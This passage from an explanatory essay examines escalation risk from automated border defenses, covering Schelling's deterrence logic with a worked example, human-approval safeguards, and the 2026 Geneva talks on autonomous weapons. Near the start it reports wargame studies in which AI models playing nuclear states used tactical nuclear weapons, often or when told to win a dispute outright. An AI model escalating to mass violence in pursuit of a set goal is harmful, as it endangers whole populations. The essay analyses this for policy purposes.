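Wargames in 2026 have also used AI models as players. Kenneth Payne, a British scholar of strategy, found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of his simulations. League and Dawson (2026) expected something similar in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, which had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. But the simulated states found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

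League and Dawson suggest that the goals set by the game cause the escalation, while other researchers blame the models themselves or the texts that developers train them on. League and Dawson's three cases, with a few runs each, cannot settle this. They add that running one model a thousand times would not remove a bias built into it. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu.

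None of these models was operating a gun, so the results matter more for command software that advises officers about a whole frontier, like the systems South Korea and NATO are developing. If League and Dawson are right, an instruction such as "let nobody hold ground on this side of the line" could add more risk than the choice of model, and a border command would naturally give such an instruction.

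### Risk on purpose

Schelling thought some risk of losing control could be useful. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government may be unable to convince anyone that it would choose a ruinous war, but it can create a situation in which war might start without anyone choosing it. He compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat and drown them both, the other will not believe the threat, but rocking the boat is more persuasive.

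By this logic an accident-prone border might seem to deter. The worked example shows why it usually would not. Suppose the line has a 10 percent chance of starting a war by accident, whatever the attacker does. An attack then brings war with probability 0.1 + 0.9p, and the attacker, with its gain of 10 and loss of 30, expects

10 − 40(0.1 + 0.9p) = 6 − 36p.

If the potential attacker stays at home, it now has an expected loss of 3 instead of zero, because the accident could happen anyway. Attacking is better whenever 6 − 36p exceeds −3, which means whenever p is below 0.25, the same threshold as before. The risk of accidents makes both countries worse off without making an attack less attractive.

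If the 10 percent risk appears only when somebody attacks, the attacker can avoid it by not attacking, and the threshold for p falls to about 0.17. Schelling's boat works the same way, since the rocking stops when the other person starts to row. An automated line would fit his theory best if it stayed under strict human control in quiet times, became more autonomous during an attack, and visibly returned to human control afterwards.

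The players in RAND's game were attempting something like this when they changed their autonomy settings. But governments are also likely to change these settings when they fear an attack is coming, which is when false targets and misread signals are most likely. The other side may then see the change as preparation to attack it. Belfer Center analysts expect senior American officials to limit the use of autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation. If China expects the same restraint, a threat to let the weapons act on their own would do little to deter it.

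### Safeguards

Human approval is the obvious protection, and it has worked under great pressure. On 26 September 1983, three weeks after the Korean airliner was shot down, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The Patriot crews of 2003 could also have questioned their system, but they did not do so in time.

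Operators can find it harder to keep doubting software that works well. In the estimate above, a wrongful shot would come up for approval once in 500 days on average. An operator who has seen the system be right for more than a year is likely to approve it, so the assumption that a person would prevent nine in ten wrongful shots may be too optimistic. A psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the 1970s wrote for CNAS (2017) that the human side of automation is often the hardest to fix. Regular drills with planted false targets might help if operators did not know when to expect them.

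*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that a weapon's designers largely determine how much oversight is possible, and that little can change once the weapon is in service. It recommends certifying weapons before the government awards a contract. For a border system, that would mean testing whether an operator can see enough to disagree with the software.

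Border defenses have more time to react than air defenses. A person on foot may need half an hour to walk from the Korean demarcation line to the fence, which leaves time to ask an operator. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour crosses a 15-kilometer strip in five minutes, which is long enough to decide about one drone but not about hundreds arriving together. The pressure to fire automatically will therefore be strongest in networks such as NATO's. Shooting down drones kills nobody aboard, but the network could mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. Misidentification in the air has not gone away since 2003. An American jet was shot down over Kuwait in early 2026, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*, though the cause was unclear and nobody died.

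After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army briefing urged Patriot units to operate manually, set aside safe areas for friendly aircraft and avoid fighting while cut off from the network, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Staying connected is harder on a border, where an attacker will try to break the links first. A gun that stops when it loses contact is safe from most accidents, but an attacker can easily disable it. Letting the gun keep firing makes it hard to disable but also hard to stop. For a line meant to prevent a war, stopping seems the better default in peacetime.

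Hotlines help after a mistake only if the other side answers. North Korea stopped answering its hotlines with the South in April 2023, so loudspeakers are now one of the few direct ways to explain a stray shot. The caller also has to know what happened. Leys mentions a proposal by Pentagon advisers for a "black box" that would record why an autonomous weapon acted as it did, but he doubts it would help once a malfunction has led to a conflict. It would be more useful in the hours before that, when a government is trying to show that a shooting was an accident.

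Declared rules can prevent some accidents. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a CNAS and Hoover Institution tabletop exercise about a South China Sea crisis in which both superpowers used large numbers of unmanned craft. The experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China ignored them. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the exercise, argued that the United States would give up little by adopting the rules because it would probably program its craft that way anyway.

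Announcing exactly when automated guns will fire is riskier on a land border, because an attacker can stay just below that threshold. A government could still announce rules that protect people, such as no automatic fire at anyone on foot, while keeping secret how it would respond to vehicles. Infiltrators could exploit such a rule by crossing on foot, so patrols would have to stop them.

### The talks in Geneva

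No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, and governments are unlikely to agree on one soon. On 21 November 2026 a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules, and the UN secretary-general had wanted that to happen in 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

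*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by about two in the morning, delegates were discussing an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were gone from the text by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The United States had earlier proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), which also lists Israel among the countries reluctant to accept binding rules.

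The countries on both sides of NATO's planned zone can veto any rules for it. Neighbors can still make their own agreements, as the two Koreas did over their guard posts in 2018, but that one has largely collapsed.
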